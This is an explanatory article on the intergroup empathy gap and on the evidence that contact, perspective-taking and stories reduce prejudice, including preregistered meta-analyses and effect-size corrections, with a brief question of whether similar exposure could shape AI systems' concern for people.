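# Intergroup contact, perspective-taking and stories as ways to widen empathy, and whether similar exposure could work on AI systems

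## What is an empathy gap, and how do researchers measure a change in it?

People tend to feel and show less concern for members of other groups than for members of their own, even when both face the same trouble. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have tried to narrow this gap by bringing groups together, asking people to imagine another person's point of view, and exposing them to other people's stories.

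In an experiment at Lancaster University in England, for example, Levine, Prosser and colleagues (2005), in *Identity and Emergency Intervention*, recruited 45 male students who supported the football club Manchester United. Each student filled in questionnaires about being a fan and then walked alone across a car park to another building. On the way, a jogger working for the researchers tripped, fell and shouted in pain. He wore a Manchester United shirt, the shirt of the rival club Liverpool, or a plain sports shirt. According to the training company LifeLabs Learning, in *When a helping culture is your goooal*, 92% of the students helped when he wore their own club's shirt, 33% when the shirt was plain and 30% when it was Liverpool's. Each percentage is based on about fifteen students, so the exact values are rough, but a difference of about 60 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

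An ingroup is a group that a person counts themselves part of, and an outgroup is one they don't. Liverpool fans are an outgroup for these students, but the boundary between ingroup and outgroup can move. In a second experiment, Levine and colleagues drew participants' attention to a broader identity that included fans of other clubs. Participants then extended their help to the man in the rival shirt, but not to the man whose shirt showed no club.

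### Sharing a feeling, feeling concern, taking a perspective

"Empathy" refers to several things that can occur separately. Zaki and Cikara (2015) distinguish taking on another person's emotional state, working out what that person thinks or feels, and caring about how the person fares. The last of these, empathic concern, means feeling for a person in need and wishing that the person fare better. Perspective-taking means imagining another person's thoughts, feelings or situation. It often comes before concern but doesn't guarantee it. People with psychopathy can report what others feel without feeling anything similar. Professional helpers sometimes still understand their clients but can no longer feel much for them. Other people share a sufferer's distress so strongly that it crowds out their concern. Opponents in an open conflict may understand each other quite well while enjoying each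 other's losses, in which case more practice at understanding is unlikely to help.

The empathy gap is the difference between the concern someone shows for their own group and the concern they show for another group in the same situation. Cikara and colleagues (2014) call it the intergroup empathy bias, and they note that "bias" here means a tendency or preference, not an error. Other papers use the term "parochial empathy".

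Prejudice, a negative bias toward a social group and its members in feeling, belief or behaviour, is related to an empathy gap but separate from it. Someone can wish an outgroup no harm and still feel more empathy for their own group. To tell whether a gap comes from extra empathy for the ingroup or reduced empathy for the outgroup, a study needs a neutral case. In the jogger experiment, someone in a plain shirt got help about as rarely as someone in a Liverpool shirt, which suggests extra help for the ingroup more than hostility to the rival. By contrast, participants in *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, a study of political groups, reported less empathy for political opponents than for neutral people, and no more for their own side than for neutral people.

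### Why the difference may matter more than the overall level

In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) doubted that making people more empathetic would fix a lack of empathy between groups. They pointed to interviews with people who had committed or attempted extreme violence against another group. These people stood out for their strong empathy for their own side, and they did not seem to lack empathy in general.

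In their first experiment, 84 Americans joined an English-speaking team for a problem-solving contest against an Arabic-speaking team. Before the contest, they read about sixteen events, eight involving people from each side, half of them good and half bad. The researchers shuffled which event went with which person, so a serious illness might happen to Beth from North Dakota or Salma from Egypt. Participants rated how good and how bad each event made them feel. Feeling good about good news and bad about bad news counted as empathy, and the gap was the score for Americans minus the score for Arabs. This measures matching feelings, which is a bit broader than empathic concern as defined above. The average score was 80.7 for Americans and 78.3 for Arabs, a gap of only 2.4 points.

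Some people had much larger gaps than others, though, and those with larger gaps were less generous on three measures. The first was how many extra problems they solved, up to 20, when each correct answer sent 10 cents to the Arab Red Crescent Society. The other two came a week later, when 68 of the participants divided a bonus between victims of the Boston Marathon bombings and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen, and said what share of US visas should go to Arabs. All three correlations were above 0.24 in size.

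Bruneau and colleagues also studied Hungarians' responses to refugees and Greeks' responses to Germans. In all three samples, empathy for the outgroup went with more help or less harm, and empathy for the ingroup went with the reverse. Each relationship held independently of the other and of the person's general disposition to feel concern. As a simplified equation:

help for the outgroup = a + b × (outgroup empathy) − c × (ingroup empathy)

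If a programme raises both kinds of empathy by k points, help changes by (b − c) × k, which is zero if b and c are equal. Raising only outgroup empathy by k points changes help by b × k. This is why Zaki and Cikara advise practitioners to shrink the gap between empathy for "us" and "them" instead of raising empathy for everyone. The 2017 evidence is correlational, however, because the researchers measured people's gaps and did not create them. Something else, such as political outlook, could cause both a large gap and a small donation.

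Attempts to narrow the gap are of three main kinds. In intergroup contact, members of different groups interact in person or online. Perspective-taking exercises ask people to imagine the thoughts, feelings or situation of an outgroup member. Stories introduce people to an outgroup through books, film, radio or other media. Researchers call this mediated contact.

Researchers now ask similar questions about AI systems because people take advice from these systems and let them act on their behalf, so it matters how much weight the systems give to human interests. Developers also shape these systems largely by exposing them to text, including through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text). This raises the question of whether the right exposure could extend a system's concern, or at least make it behave as a concerned person would.

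### Measuring a change in the gap

To see whether an intervention narrows the gap, researchers need four averages: concern for the ingroup and for the outgroup, each with and without the intervention. In *Minding the Gap*, for example, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015) randomly assigned 322 Americans to one of two invented teams, the Eagles and the Rattlers, which competed for a small cash prize. Some participants read only one line about an event that happened to each person, while others first read a short description of that person's life. Some participants read about mild events and others about more severe ones.

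| Events | Text | Empathy for own team | Empathy for rival team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Event only | 67.8 | 55.4 | 12.4 |
| Mild | With description | 57.7 | 52.5 | 5.2 |
| Severe | Event only | 77.5 | 67.5 | 10.0 |
| Severe | With description | 73.9 | 70.2 | 3.7 |

Across mild and severe events combined, the gap fell from 11.3 points to 4.5. With mild events, empathy for the rival team fell by about 3 points, and the gap narrowed only because empathy for the participants' own team fell by 10. With severe events, empathy for rivals rose by 2.7 points. Each cell held between 71 and 91 people, so chance could easily produce shifts of 3 points, and the safest reading is that empathy for rivals stayed about the same. A narrower gap therefore need not mean more concern for outsiders. The experiment also shows that a gap can appear between groups with no history, since the teams had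 existed for only a few minutes.

Most studies of empathic concern rely on self-reports. In the usual method, described in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020), participants rate how compassionate, tender or sympathetic they feel, with unrelated adjectives mixed in to disguise the purpose. Politeness and wishful thinking can distort these ratings, but they separate concern from distress more easily than facial or bodily measures, which mostly register how pleasant and how intense a feeling is. Some studies use brain imaging instead, usually with very few people. *A Meta-Analysis of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies on In-Group and Out-Group Categorization* pools 30 studies of stronger responses to the ingroup during empathy tasks, with a median sample of about 20.

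### Reading an effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers express results in units of the outcome's normal spread. The standard deviation measures that spread, that is, how far individual scores typically lie from the average. The standard effect size is

d = (average of treated people − average of untreated people) / standard deviation

In the Eagles and Rattlers experiment, the gap fell by 6.8 points and its standard deviation was about 17.4, so the effect size, d, was roughly 0.39 (6.8 divided by 17.4). Some papers report g, which is d corrected for small samples, or write the result as a number of standard deviations, σ.

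Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2021) provide the broadest set of these figures for prejudice in *Prejudice Reduction*, a review of 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019 that found an average d of 0.36. They converted this effect into points on a "feeling thermometer", a survey question on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In a 2016 survey, Americans' ratings of Black people had a standard deviation of 21.2. Since 0.36 × 21.2 = 7.6, the average intervention would raise a person's rating by about 8 points, for example from 40 to 48. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay people rose from 30.9 in 1984 to 60.7 in 2016, a d of 1.09.

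Surveys often yield a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two things vary together. For two groups of equal size the conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.21, the size found in the best-known review of contact studies, becomes 0.42 / √(1 − 0.044) = 0.43. The formula changes only the unit, so the result is no stronger evidence of cause than the correlation was.

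### Why the average is probably too high

To test whether a treatment causes a change in empathy, researchers randomly choose who receives it. Otherwise, people who already like an outgroup may be more likely to seek out its members, and their existing warmth would look like an effect of the contact. Paluck and colleagues therefore included only randomised experiments in their review. Randomisation does not, however, prevent bias in which studies get published.

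Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, which inflates average effects. It distorts the results of small studies most. When treated and untreated groups each have n people, the standard error of d (the typical error that chance puts into the estimate) is roughly √(2/n). Journals have traditionally looked for results at least about two standard errors from zero. A study with 25 people per group needs a d of about 0.57 to reach that threshold, while one with 78 per group needs about 0.32. If journals publish only studies that reach it, the small ones will show large effects whatever the true effect is.

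The 418 experiments show this pattern. Paluck and colleagues sorted them into five bands by the number of people treated. The average effect was 0.61 in the smallest studies, which treated 25 people or fewer, and fell with each larger band to 0.42, 0.37, 0.34 and then 0.19 in studies that treated 78 or more. On the thermometer, 0.19 is about 4 points. When they extended the trend to a hypothetical study large enough to eliminate chance error, the predicted effect was close to zero. That prediction is lower than the average in the largest studies, and it assumes that small and large studies test equally strong treatments. An average near 0.19 seems a more reasonable starting point than 0.36.

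Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever measure happened to work, because they publicly fix a study's main outcomes before they analyse the results. Only 8% of the 418 experiments were preregistered, had open data, or both.

Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets (2025) retested a promising result in *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*. An earlier team had reported that a few sentences describing empathy as an unlimited resource made people more empathic toward outgroups than sentences describing it as limited, with an effect of 0.42 in one study. Tagesson and colleagues calculated that they needed 740 people, divided among five conditions, for a 95% chance of detecting an effect that large. They ran five preregistered studies with 4,776 participants, testing this message and several others. In general, the interventions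 failed to raise empathy or donations. Telling people that empathy is limited often lowered it, so part of the original difference may have come from the discouraging message.

Much of this evidence also doesn't measure the empathy gap directly. In the experiments that Paluck and colleagues collected, about two-thirds of the outcomes were survey questions about attitudes or beliefs, only 7% were behavioural, and few measured empathy. Attitudes are an uncertain guide to empathy and behaviour, because in several field experiments people treated the outgroup better while their stated attitudes stayed the same. Three-quarters of the experiments tested brief, cheap treatments, and only 8% of those measured any outcome a day or more later.

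## Does meeting members of another group reduce prejudice?

Intergroup contact has a longer research record than any other method for improving relations between groups. In the 1940s, social scientists in the United States began to study what happened when Black and white people worked or lived together. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, recount some of the early results. White seamen in the merchant marine held more positive racial attitudes the more voyages they had made with Black crewmates. In New York, two housing projects assigned flats without regard to race, while two in Newark put Black and white tenants in separate buildings. White women in the New York projects thought more highly of their Black neighbours than white women in the Newark projects did.

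The psychologist Gordon Allport drew on studies like these in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) to propose what researchers now call the contact hypothesis, that contact between groups can reduce prejudice under four conditions. The groups need equal status within the situation, common goals, cooperation toward those goals, and support for the contact from authorities, law or custom. Privates in a mixed army unit come close to meeting all four, since they hold the same rank, share the unit's tasks, depend on each other and answer to the same officers. Allport didn't expect casual contact to help, and he warned that more of it would bring more trouble.

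Hundreds of studies followed. Nearly all of them measure prejudice or relations between groups, not the empathy gap itself.

### The estimates before preregistration

Pettigrew and Tropp collected 515 studies written between 1940 and 2000, with 250,089 participants in 38 countries. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was about −0.21, which is equivalent to 0.43σ, or about 9 points on the feeling thermometer. In 94% of the samples, people with more contact showed less prejudice. Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that there was little need for further demonstrations that contact can lessen prejudice. However, only 5% of the studies were randomised experiments. Most were surveys or field studies, in which people typically reported their own level of contact.

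*Can We Really Reduce Ethnic Prejudice Outside the Lab?* (Lemmer and Wagner, 2015) covers only programmes run in schools, universities and similar places to improve relations between ethnic groups, such as structured discussions or cooperative learning in mixed classes. In 79 comparisons with a control group, covering 9,212 people, the average effect shortly after the programme was 0.28σ. In eight comparisons where attitudes were measured again between one month and a year later, the average was 0.23σ, so the effect seems to last for a while. Programmes in places with a history of serious conflict, such as Northern Ireland, Cyprus and the Middle East, did about as well as programmes elsewhere (0.31σ against 0.27σ). Ethnic majorities changed more than minorities (0.38σ against 0.20σ).

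These results are encouraging, but only 19 of the 79 comparisons assigned people at random, and none of the studies measured how participants behaved toward the other group. About a fifth of the comparisons tested indirect contact, through stories or computers, instead of meetings in person.

Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, used stricter criteria, including only studies that randomly assigned face-to-face contact and measured the outcome at least a day after the contact began. They found 27 such studies up to July 2016. The average effect was 0.39σ, and 24 of the 27 estimates were positive, so the experiments seemed at first to confirm the older surveys.

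Three of the experiments had a pre-analysis plan, a detailed form of preregistration that also specifies the statistical methods. Their average effect was 0.016σ, compared with 0.451σ for the others. Three studies are little evidence for any conclusion, and contact might have worked badly in their particular settings, which were doorsteps in Miami, computer classes for Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria, and the Norwegian army. Still, the difference was large enough to raise doubts about the other experiments.

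The average also depended heavily on which group the prejudice was against, falling to 0.20σ without the studies about people with disabilities. No experiment on racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25, although racial prejudice among adults was the original reason for studying contact.

### Starting from the registries

Later reviews could include more preregistered experiments. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) reports that the economist Gwen-Jirō Clochard pooled 44 papers in 2024 and found an overall effect of 0.22 standard deviations, but only about 0.13 in the 13 preregistered studies.

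Lowe, also an economist, then pooled only preregistered experiments. To avoid publication bias, he searched three public registries of preregistered studies instead of published papers. Among 2,483 entries from before 2024, he judged 53 experiments eligible and found results, published or not, for 41 of them. These experiments covered 39,623 people in 23 countries. From each one, he took the effects on every available outcome that the researchers had named beforehand as primary. On average, the papers reported 92% of the primary outcomes named beforehand.

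Contact alone had an average effect of 0.08σ. Studies isolate this effect by having everyone take part in a similar activity and varying only whom they do it with. For example, researchers assign some footballers to mixed teams and others to teams drawn from a single group. An effect of 0.08σ is less than 2 points on the thermometer. On a yes-or-no question, it would raise the share of people giving the tolerant answer from 50% to 54%.

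Other experiments compared people in a mixed programme with people who got no programme. Their average effect was somewhat higher, at 0.13σ, but contact doesn't account for all of it, because the activity itself can change people. For example, Lowe and colleagues ran youth camps for Hindu and Muslim boys in India. The camps as a whole improved relations by 0.10 to 0.15σ, but giving a boy more teammates of the other religion made no overall difference. There was some evidence that lectures on an inclusive national identity had helped.

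The most recent review is Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, which covers 61 papers on in-person contact with more than 30,000 participants. It includes experiments with and without preregistration. The average is 0.292σ, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.214 to 0.371, which is higher than his 2024 figure. The estimates have therefore not fallen steadily from one review to the next. The overall average goes up or down with the mix of studies, but in each review that includes both kinds of experiment, the preregistered ones show much smaller effects:

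| Review | Randomised studies pooled | All studies | Preregistered only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 experiments | 0.39σ | 0.016σ |
| Clochard's 2024 review | 44 papers | 0.22σ | 0.13σ |
| Clochard, 2026 | 61 papers | 0.29σ | 0.15σ |
| Lowe, contact alone | 25 experiments | not applicable | 0.08σ |
| Lowe, whole programmes | 22 experiments | not applicable | 0.13σ |

Clochard also ran an online experiment to assess how well the contact in each of the 61 papers met conditions such as equal status and common goals. Participants read descriptions of how people had met and rated, from 0 to 100, how far the design met each condition. A second group guessed the first group's average ratings, with a better chance of a bonus for closer guesses. Researchers claimed to meet at least one condition in all but eight of the papers. The second group's average scores ran from about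 60 to 69 depending on the condition, and no paper scored above 90 on any of them. So the contact studied in these papers mostly falls somewhat short of what Allport described.

### Why preregistered experiments show less

Self-selection probably explains part of the difference between the surveys and the experiments, since tolerant people are more likely to seek contact. It can't explain the whole fall in effect size, however, because the 27 experiments that Paluck, Green and Green collected were all randomised and still had an average effect of 0.39σ.

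Publication bias probably played a part too, since the larger of those 27 experiments tended to find weaker effects. The older experiments seem especially vulnerable to it. Pettigrew and Tropp report a correlation of −0.336 for their 36 experimental samples, which is equivalent to 0.71σ and much stronger than the correlation for surveys. They took this as a sign that better research finds stronger effects, but selective reporting could have inflated the experimental average considerably. The samples averaged only about 82 people (2,947 in total), and with 41 people per group, an effect has to reach about 0.43σ to be statistically significant.

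Researchers also have some freedom to choose which outcomes to emphasise. If contact has no effect on any of ten unrelated measures, there is still a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test, and researchers may then write their paper around it. Paluck, Green and Green used the outcome each paper focused on, so any such choice carried over into their average. Lowe instead averaged all the available primary outcomes.

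A review's result can depend as much on how the reviewer reads each paper as on which papers are included. Thirteen of Lowe's experiments also appear in Clochard's 2024 review. Clochard's coding gave them an average effect of 0.12σ, and Lowe's gave 0.04σ. The 0.08σ difference between these two careful readings is as large as Lowe's estimate for contact alone.

This helps to reconcile the two most recent reviews. Clochard's 2026 figure for preregistered studies, 0.152σ, combines studies of contact alone with studies of whole programmes, and it uses the main outcomes reported in the finished articles, not only those named in advance. Its confidence interval runs from 0.082 to 0.222, which includes Lowe's 0.13σ for whole programmes and starts just above his 0.08σ for contact alone.

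Some of the fall may be real. Only three of Lowe's 41 experiments appear among the 27 from 2019, and his set has more adults over 25 and far more people outside rich countries. Preregistered experiments are also newer, and Clochard finds that effects decline with publication year, which predicts effect size better than sample size does. So it is hard to say exactly how much of the difference comes from selective reporting.

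Statistical corrections don't settle the matter either. Paluck, Green and Green extended the trend in their data to an experiment large enough to have no chance error. The predicted effect was −0.014σ, but the confidence interval ran from −0.46 to 0.43, which rules out very little. Clochard applied a related method to his larger set and got 0.237σ. Because researchers may have massaged their significant positive results, he also made a more conservative estimate of the average from all the other results, and got 0.17σ. It seems most reasonable for someone planning a programme to expect an effect of 0.10 to 0.15σ, or less if the programme offers only contact.

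### What a new programme can expect

An average of 0.08σ doesn't mean that every programme has an effect of 0.08σ. Lowe's model has two levels:

estimated effect = true effect of that programme + chance error

true effect of that programme = average effect + whatever is particular to that programme

After allowing for chance error, Lowe estimates that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.1σ. If that figure and the average of 0.08σ were known exactly, 95% of programmes would have true effects between about −0.12 and 0.28σ (0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.1). Both figures are uncertain because they come from only 25 experiments, so Lowe's 95% predictive interval is wider, from about −0.2 to 0.35σ. A predictive interval describes where the true effect of the next programme is likely to fall, whereas a confidence interval describes how uncertain the average is.

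The middle half of the predicted effects runs from about 0 to 0.15σ, so roughly a quarter of future programmes should leave relations between the groups worse than they would otherwise have been. Most of that harm would be slight, and only about one programme in forty should do worse than −0.2σ. Just 8 of Clochard's 209 outcomes were significantly negative, but that is compatible with these predictions, because an ordinary experiment can't distinguish an effect of −0.05σ from zero.

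### The puzzle of online contact

Seven of Lowe's 41 experiments took place online, and their effects were about 0.25σ larger than those of the in-person experiments. The difference remained after he adjusted for how long the contact lasted and when the researchers measured the outcome. Typically, a Democrat and a Republican in the United States exchange text messages. Rossiter and Carlson (2024) had some people discuss the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party and had others write an essay about it on their own. Three days later, those who had talked were 0.36σ less hostile toward the other party than those who had written essays.

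It is strange that typing to a stranger would reduce prejudice more than playing on the same team or sharing a room. Lowe offers three explanations. People may feel less anxious when they meet a member of another group online. Online experiments may be more carefully run, with participants who pay closer attention to the conversation and the questions. Or participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is more likely in an artificial setting. Online contact is a cheap and promising tool if it works by lowering anxiety, but if participants are guessing the hypothesis, part of the measured effect isn't real.

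The type of group may matter as well. Six of the seven online experiments concerned political parties, so any difference between online and in-person contact could partly reflect how party hostility differs from other kinds of prejudice. The seventh concerned religion and also found a strong effect, but it is only one experiment. In Lemmer and Wagner's eight controlled comparisons involving ethnic groups, however, online contact had an average effect of 0.08σ, which was not statistically significant. We can't conclude that online contact works better until researchers randomly assign people to meet online or in person, as Lowe recommends.

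### Is contact proven?

In 2019, Paluck, Green and Green concluded that the question was still unsettled. Two years later, Thomas Pettigrew, who studied under Allport, wrote that contact theory is "one of the best-supported theories in social psychology". Its defenders can point to more than the number of studies.

Pettigrew and Tropp tested for self-selection directly. If the correlation arose because tolerant people seek contact, it should be strongest where people could choose whether to have contact. Instead, it was strongest where participants had no choice, averaging −0.280, compared with −0.190 where they had some choice and −0.218 where they had full choice. The studies without choice were also better in other ways. Once Pettigrew and Tropp accounted for study quality, choice made no difference, which is still not what self-selection would predict.

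Studies that follow the same people over time also support the defenders. Prejudiced people do avoid contact, but in most of the analyses that Pettigrew and Tropp cite, contact predicts lower prejudice more strongly than prejudice predicts less contact. Later research in South Africa also found that positive contact predicted lower prejudice over time. These studies make it less likely that the correlation exists only because prejudiced people avoid contact. They can't rule out a third factor, such as a new job or a move to a university, that brings a person both more contact and more tolerant company.

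Pettigrew and Tropp also ran six checks for publication bias, and five were reassuring. It would take more than 1,200 missing studies with an average effect of zero to make the overall result non-significant. Large and small samples showed similar correlations. A plot of the results was roughly symmetrical, and when a standard method filled in the apparently missing studies, the estimate went up slightly. Unpublished work, mostly graduate dissertations, showed a slightly stronger link than published work. The sixth check modelled how a study's statistical significance affects its chance of publication. After that adjustment, the overall relationship was no longer significant, though a smaller one (−0.11) remained in the 118 samples with strong control groups.

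These defences rest on different parts of the evidence, so they are weaker together than they look separately. About 70% of the samples came from surveys and field studies, so the reassurance about publication bias comes mainly from research that can't show cause. The clearest evidence of cause came from the 36 experimental samples, which were small and so most vulnerable to publication bias. Large preregistered experiments avoid both problems, so their lower estimates should carry more weight.

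*Intergroup Contact is Reliably Associated with Reduced Prejudice* (Van Assche, Swart and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 34 studies and 63,945 people in 19 countries. The link between contact and better attitudes was about as strong among people who perceived a high threat from the other group (r = 0.19) as among those who perceived a low one (r = 0.18). The correlations were also similar for high and low perceived discrimination (0.23 and 0.20). Critics have suggested that contact fails among people who feel threatened or discriminated against. These results are good evidence that the link persists among them, but the data are correlational, so they can't show how much of the link is due to contact in either group.

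The preregistered experiments in Lowe's set also have limits. The median programme involved one hour of contact, and half introduced each participant to only one member of the outgroup. None concerned race relations. Researchers also cannot assign people to become friends, and Pettigrew and Tropp found that contact was somewhat more strongly linked to lower prejudice when it was measured as friendship.

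More time together doesn't seem to be enough, however. In Lowe's data, programmes of four hours or more had slightly smaller effects than the average. Norwegian recruits who shared rooms with ethnic minority soldiers for eight weeks came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to believe that immigrants make Norway a better place to live. In Hungary, researchers randomised the seating plans of school classes, which gave pupils several hundred hours beside a classmate of another ethnicity. They detected no effect on discrimination or friendship among more than two thousand pupils. Lowe still thinks contact is worth pursuing, because changing a seating plan costs almost nothing and could reach millions of children, so even an effect of 0.05σ would be worth having.

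A more serious limitation is that many experiments measure the effect of extra contact among people who have already had some. In Pettigrew and Tropp's data, the correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.244 when the control group had no earlier contact with the outgroup and −0.138 when it had a lot. So the difference in prejudice between segregated and mixed societies could be larger than the effect measured in any of these experiments.

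Most experiments also assign individuals and compare people from the same village or school. If participants influence their neighbours, the comparison group improves too and the measured effect shrinks. If local norms limit how much participants change, a programme that reached everyone might achieve more. Grady and colleagues (2023) therefore assigned whole communities in a region of Nigeria where farmers and cattle herders were in conflict. In ten communities, mixed committees spent money on shared projects such as boreholes, and there were public forums and mediation for local leaders. Five other communities served as controls. After 18 months, people in the ten communities reported better attitudes and felt safer, although most of them had not taken part in the activities. With only fifteen communities and several activities at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement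 was due to contact.

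## How does contact work, and does goodwill spread beyond the people met?

Some contact programmes work better than others, and people who plan them want to know why. Early contact theorists mainly emphasised knowledge of the other group. In the mid-twentieth century, the Human Relations Movement in the United States promoted "Brotherhood Dinners" each February, where people from different groups could learn how similar they were (Pettigrew and Tropp, *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, 2008). Researchers later became more interested in feelings. Many people are nervous about meeting members of an outgroup, and a good meeting could make them less nervous or lead them to care about the other person's troubles.

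### Anxiety, empathy and knowledge

A mediator is a variable that carries part of an effect from its cause to its outcome. Pettigrew and Tropp found 54 studies of contact and prejudice that also measured a possible mediator: knowledge about the outgroup, anxiety about meeting its members, or empathy. They counted perspective-taking as part of empathy because too few studies separated the two.

| Mediator | Samples | People | Correlation with contact | Correlation with prejudice | Share of the link between contact and prejudice |
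|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 17 | 2,543 | 0.22 | −0.14 | 6% |
| Anxiety | 60 | 13,343 | −0.29 | 0.37 | 31% |
| Empathy | 14 | 2,362 | 0.35 | −0.41 | 30% |

The shares in the last column follow from the formula

share = a × b / c

where a is the correlation between contact and the mediator, b is the relationship between the mediator and prejudice among people with the same amount of contact, and c is the overall correlation between contact and prejudice. For empathy, a is 0.35, b is −0.32 and c is −0.37, which gives 0.30.

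People with more contact report more empathy, and empathy and anxiety each account for nearly a third of the link between contact and prejudice. These shares overlap, since anxious people also tend to report less empathy (r = −0.32). In nine samples that covered both, anxiety and empathy together accounted for about half of the link. Knowing more about the other group seems to matter much less. Pettigrew and Tropp suggest that anxiety may have to fall before people can feel much empathy, but they had no data on which changes first.

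The main problem with these figures is that the analysis rests on correlations, and very different causes can produce the same correlations. Publication bias is probably a smaller problem, since ten of the 14 empathy samples came from unpublished work and the relationships were no stronger in published studies than in unpublished ones.

Pettigrew and Tropp's model assumes that contact raises empathy, which then lowers prejudice. But contact could instead lower prejudice, which then raises empathy. In this reversed model, the same formula and three correlations imply that prejudice accounts for 34% of the link between contact and empathy. The reversed model does about as well as the original, so the correlations are not evidence for one over the other.

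Both stories may also be wrong, and calm, empathic people may simply seek out more contact. In *Breaking the Bubble*, Blattner and Rasocha (2025) ran a field experiment in Brazil that paid people well to go through with conversations across party lines, and found that the most hostile partisans were the ones who avoided such conversations. If that holds elsewhere, survey respondents with little contact will include many of the most hostile people, and probably many of the most anxious, whatever effect contact has. Pettigrew and Tropp acknowledge that they can't infer causes directly from their results.

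Randomly assigning contact can show that contact lowers anxiety, but not that lower anxiety reduces prejudice. The people whose anxiety falls most may also have met friendlier partners, for example, and the partner's friendliness might be what reduced their prejudice. To test whether changes in anxiety or empathy reduce prejudice, researchers would have to change them separately from contact.

### Experiments that varied the conditions

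Researchers can also learn how contact works by comparing different kinds of contact. Allport's four conditions (equal status, common goals, cooperation and support from authorities) are the obvious features to vary, but few researchers have randomised any of them.

Lowe, whose review of preregistered experiments gave the 0.08σ estimate for contact alone, also ran an experiment in a cricket league in India. He randomly assigned men to single-caste or mixed-caste teams (a caste is a hereditary social group) and randomised which teams played each other, so some men met other castes mainly as teammates and others mainly as opponents. Having teammates from other castes had strong positive effects on behaviour. When players later chose a team for a future match, those whose teammates had all come from other castes picked roughly 50% more men from other castes than players from single-caste teams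 did. The estimated effects of playing against other castes were slightly negative, but too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

Lowe also varied the pay, rewarding some teams for their joint performance and the men on other teams for their individual performance. The benefits of a mixed team were similar either way, so a bit of rivalry between teammates did no harm once they shared the goal of winning.

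These results fit Allport's view that common goals help, but they don't isolate the effect of those goals. As Clochard points out, playing against someone is also less pleasant than playing alongside them and less likely to lead to friendship. Most attempts to change one condition at a time have the same problem.

Ghosh (2023), in *Religious Divisions and Production Technology*, looked more closely at cooperation. He randomly assigned 586 men at a food factory in West Bengal to either all-Hindu or mixed Hindu and Muslim teams for four months. Some jobs needed constant coordination. On a fast conveyor belt, each worker picked up every second or third item, and if one man couldn't keep up, the whole line had to slow down. Other jobs needed much less coordination. In the mixing room, one man weighed the ingredients, another arranged buckets of flour and a third did the mixing.

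Religious mixing caused friction. Men in mixed teams were about 4 percentage points, or 50%, more likely to say that a given teammate had blamed them for poor work. At the start, production lines with mixed teams in the high-coordination jobs produced over 20% less than lines with mixed teams in the other jobs, but the difference had fallen below 1% by the end of the fourth month.

Despite the friction, mixing improved Hindu workers' attitudes toward Muslims in the high-coordination jobs, while it had little or no effect on them in the low-coordination jobs. Ghosh thinks many Hindus began with low expectations of how hard Muslims would work. About half of the Hindus had been working in all-Hindu teams, whereas every Muslim already worked alongside Hindus. Muslim workers then made extra effort, for example by giving up their breaks for Hindu teammates, and the Hindus gradually revised their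 expectations. Teams whose Hindu members had more past contact with Muslims lost little or no output, which fits this account.

If Ghosh is right, the right kind of knowledge may matter more than Pettigrew and Tropp's figures suggest. Knowing about another group's customs in general may do little to change the mind of a man who thinks its members are lazy, but working with them on the same conveyor belt for a few months could. The evidence on attitudes is limited, however, because it comes from workers' own answers in a phone survey that asked mainly about co-workers of the other religion.

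Status is easier to manipulate online, where partners can't see each other's clothes or hear each other's accents. In *Interacting as equals reduces partisan polarization in Mexico*, Greene, Rossiter and colleagues (2025) arranged 1,227 pairs of people who supported opposing parties. According to Lowe, each pair spent ten minutes answering trivia questions and discussing whether citizens care more about friendship or professional success. In some pairs, both partners' answers counted equally toward the reward, and in others only one partner's did. Both kinds of contact made people behave more tolerantly toward the other side immediately afterwards, but three weeks later only the effect of equal contact remained.

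### Good conditions and small effects

These experiments reasonably support the idea that Allport's conditions help, but the evidence that contact under good conditions is enough to change much is less encouraging. Lowe's review includes 14 in-person experiments that met all four conditions, and their average effect was slightly smaller than that of the full set. Those that also involved many hours of contact averaged only about 0.05σ.

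Clochard found something similar in his larger set of papers. Designs that raters scored higher on common goals tended to have smaller effects, by about 0.07σ for every ten points on the 100-point scale. He treats this as a description of the literature, not as evidence that common goals do harm. The average ratings ran from 43 to 86, so his data contain few designs with no shared purpose. Common goals may matter a great deal up to a point and very little beyond it. Together, the features his statistical model selected explained less than 30% of the variation in effects.

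In the Hungarian seating experiment, one of the best tests of contact under everyday conditions, sharing a desk did not reduce discrimination. According to *Rearranging the Desk Chairs*, the ethnic mix of the year group made no difference to discrimination either. However, Lowe notes that students in year groups with more Roma students had more friendships across ethnic lines.

Ghosh's results suggest a possible explanation. Two pupils who share a desk may listen to the same teacher and copy from the same board without depending on each other, which makes them more like the men in the mixing room than the men on the conveyor belt. So although Lowe counts this experiment among those with favourable conditions, the pupils may have cooperated little.

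The Norwegian army results are harder to explain this way. Recruits who roomed with ethnic minority soldiers also trained with them, and Lowe puts their contact at over a thousand hours. Yet only their opinion of immigrants' work ethic improved, while their broader view of immigration stayed the same. That opinion is close to the belief that Ghosh thinks changed in the factory. In a related experiment, men who shared rooms with women became more egalitarian, but the researchers found no remaining effect six months later.

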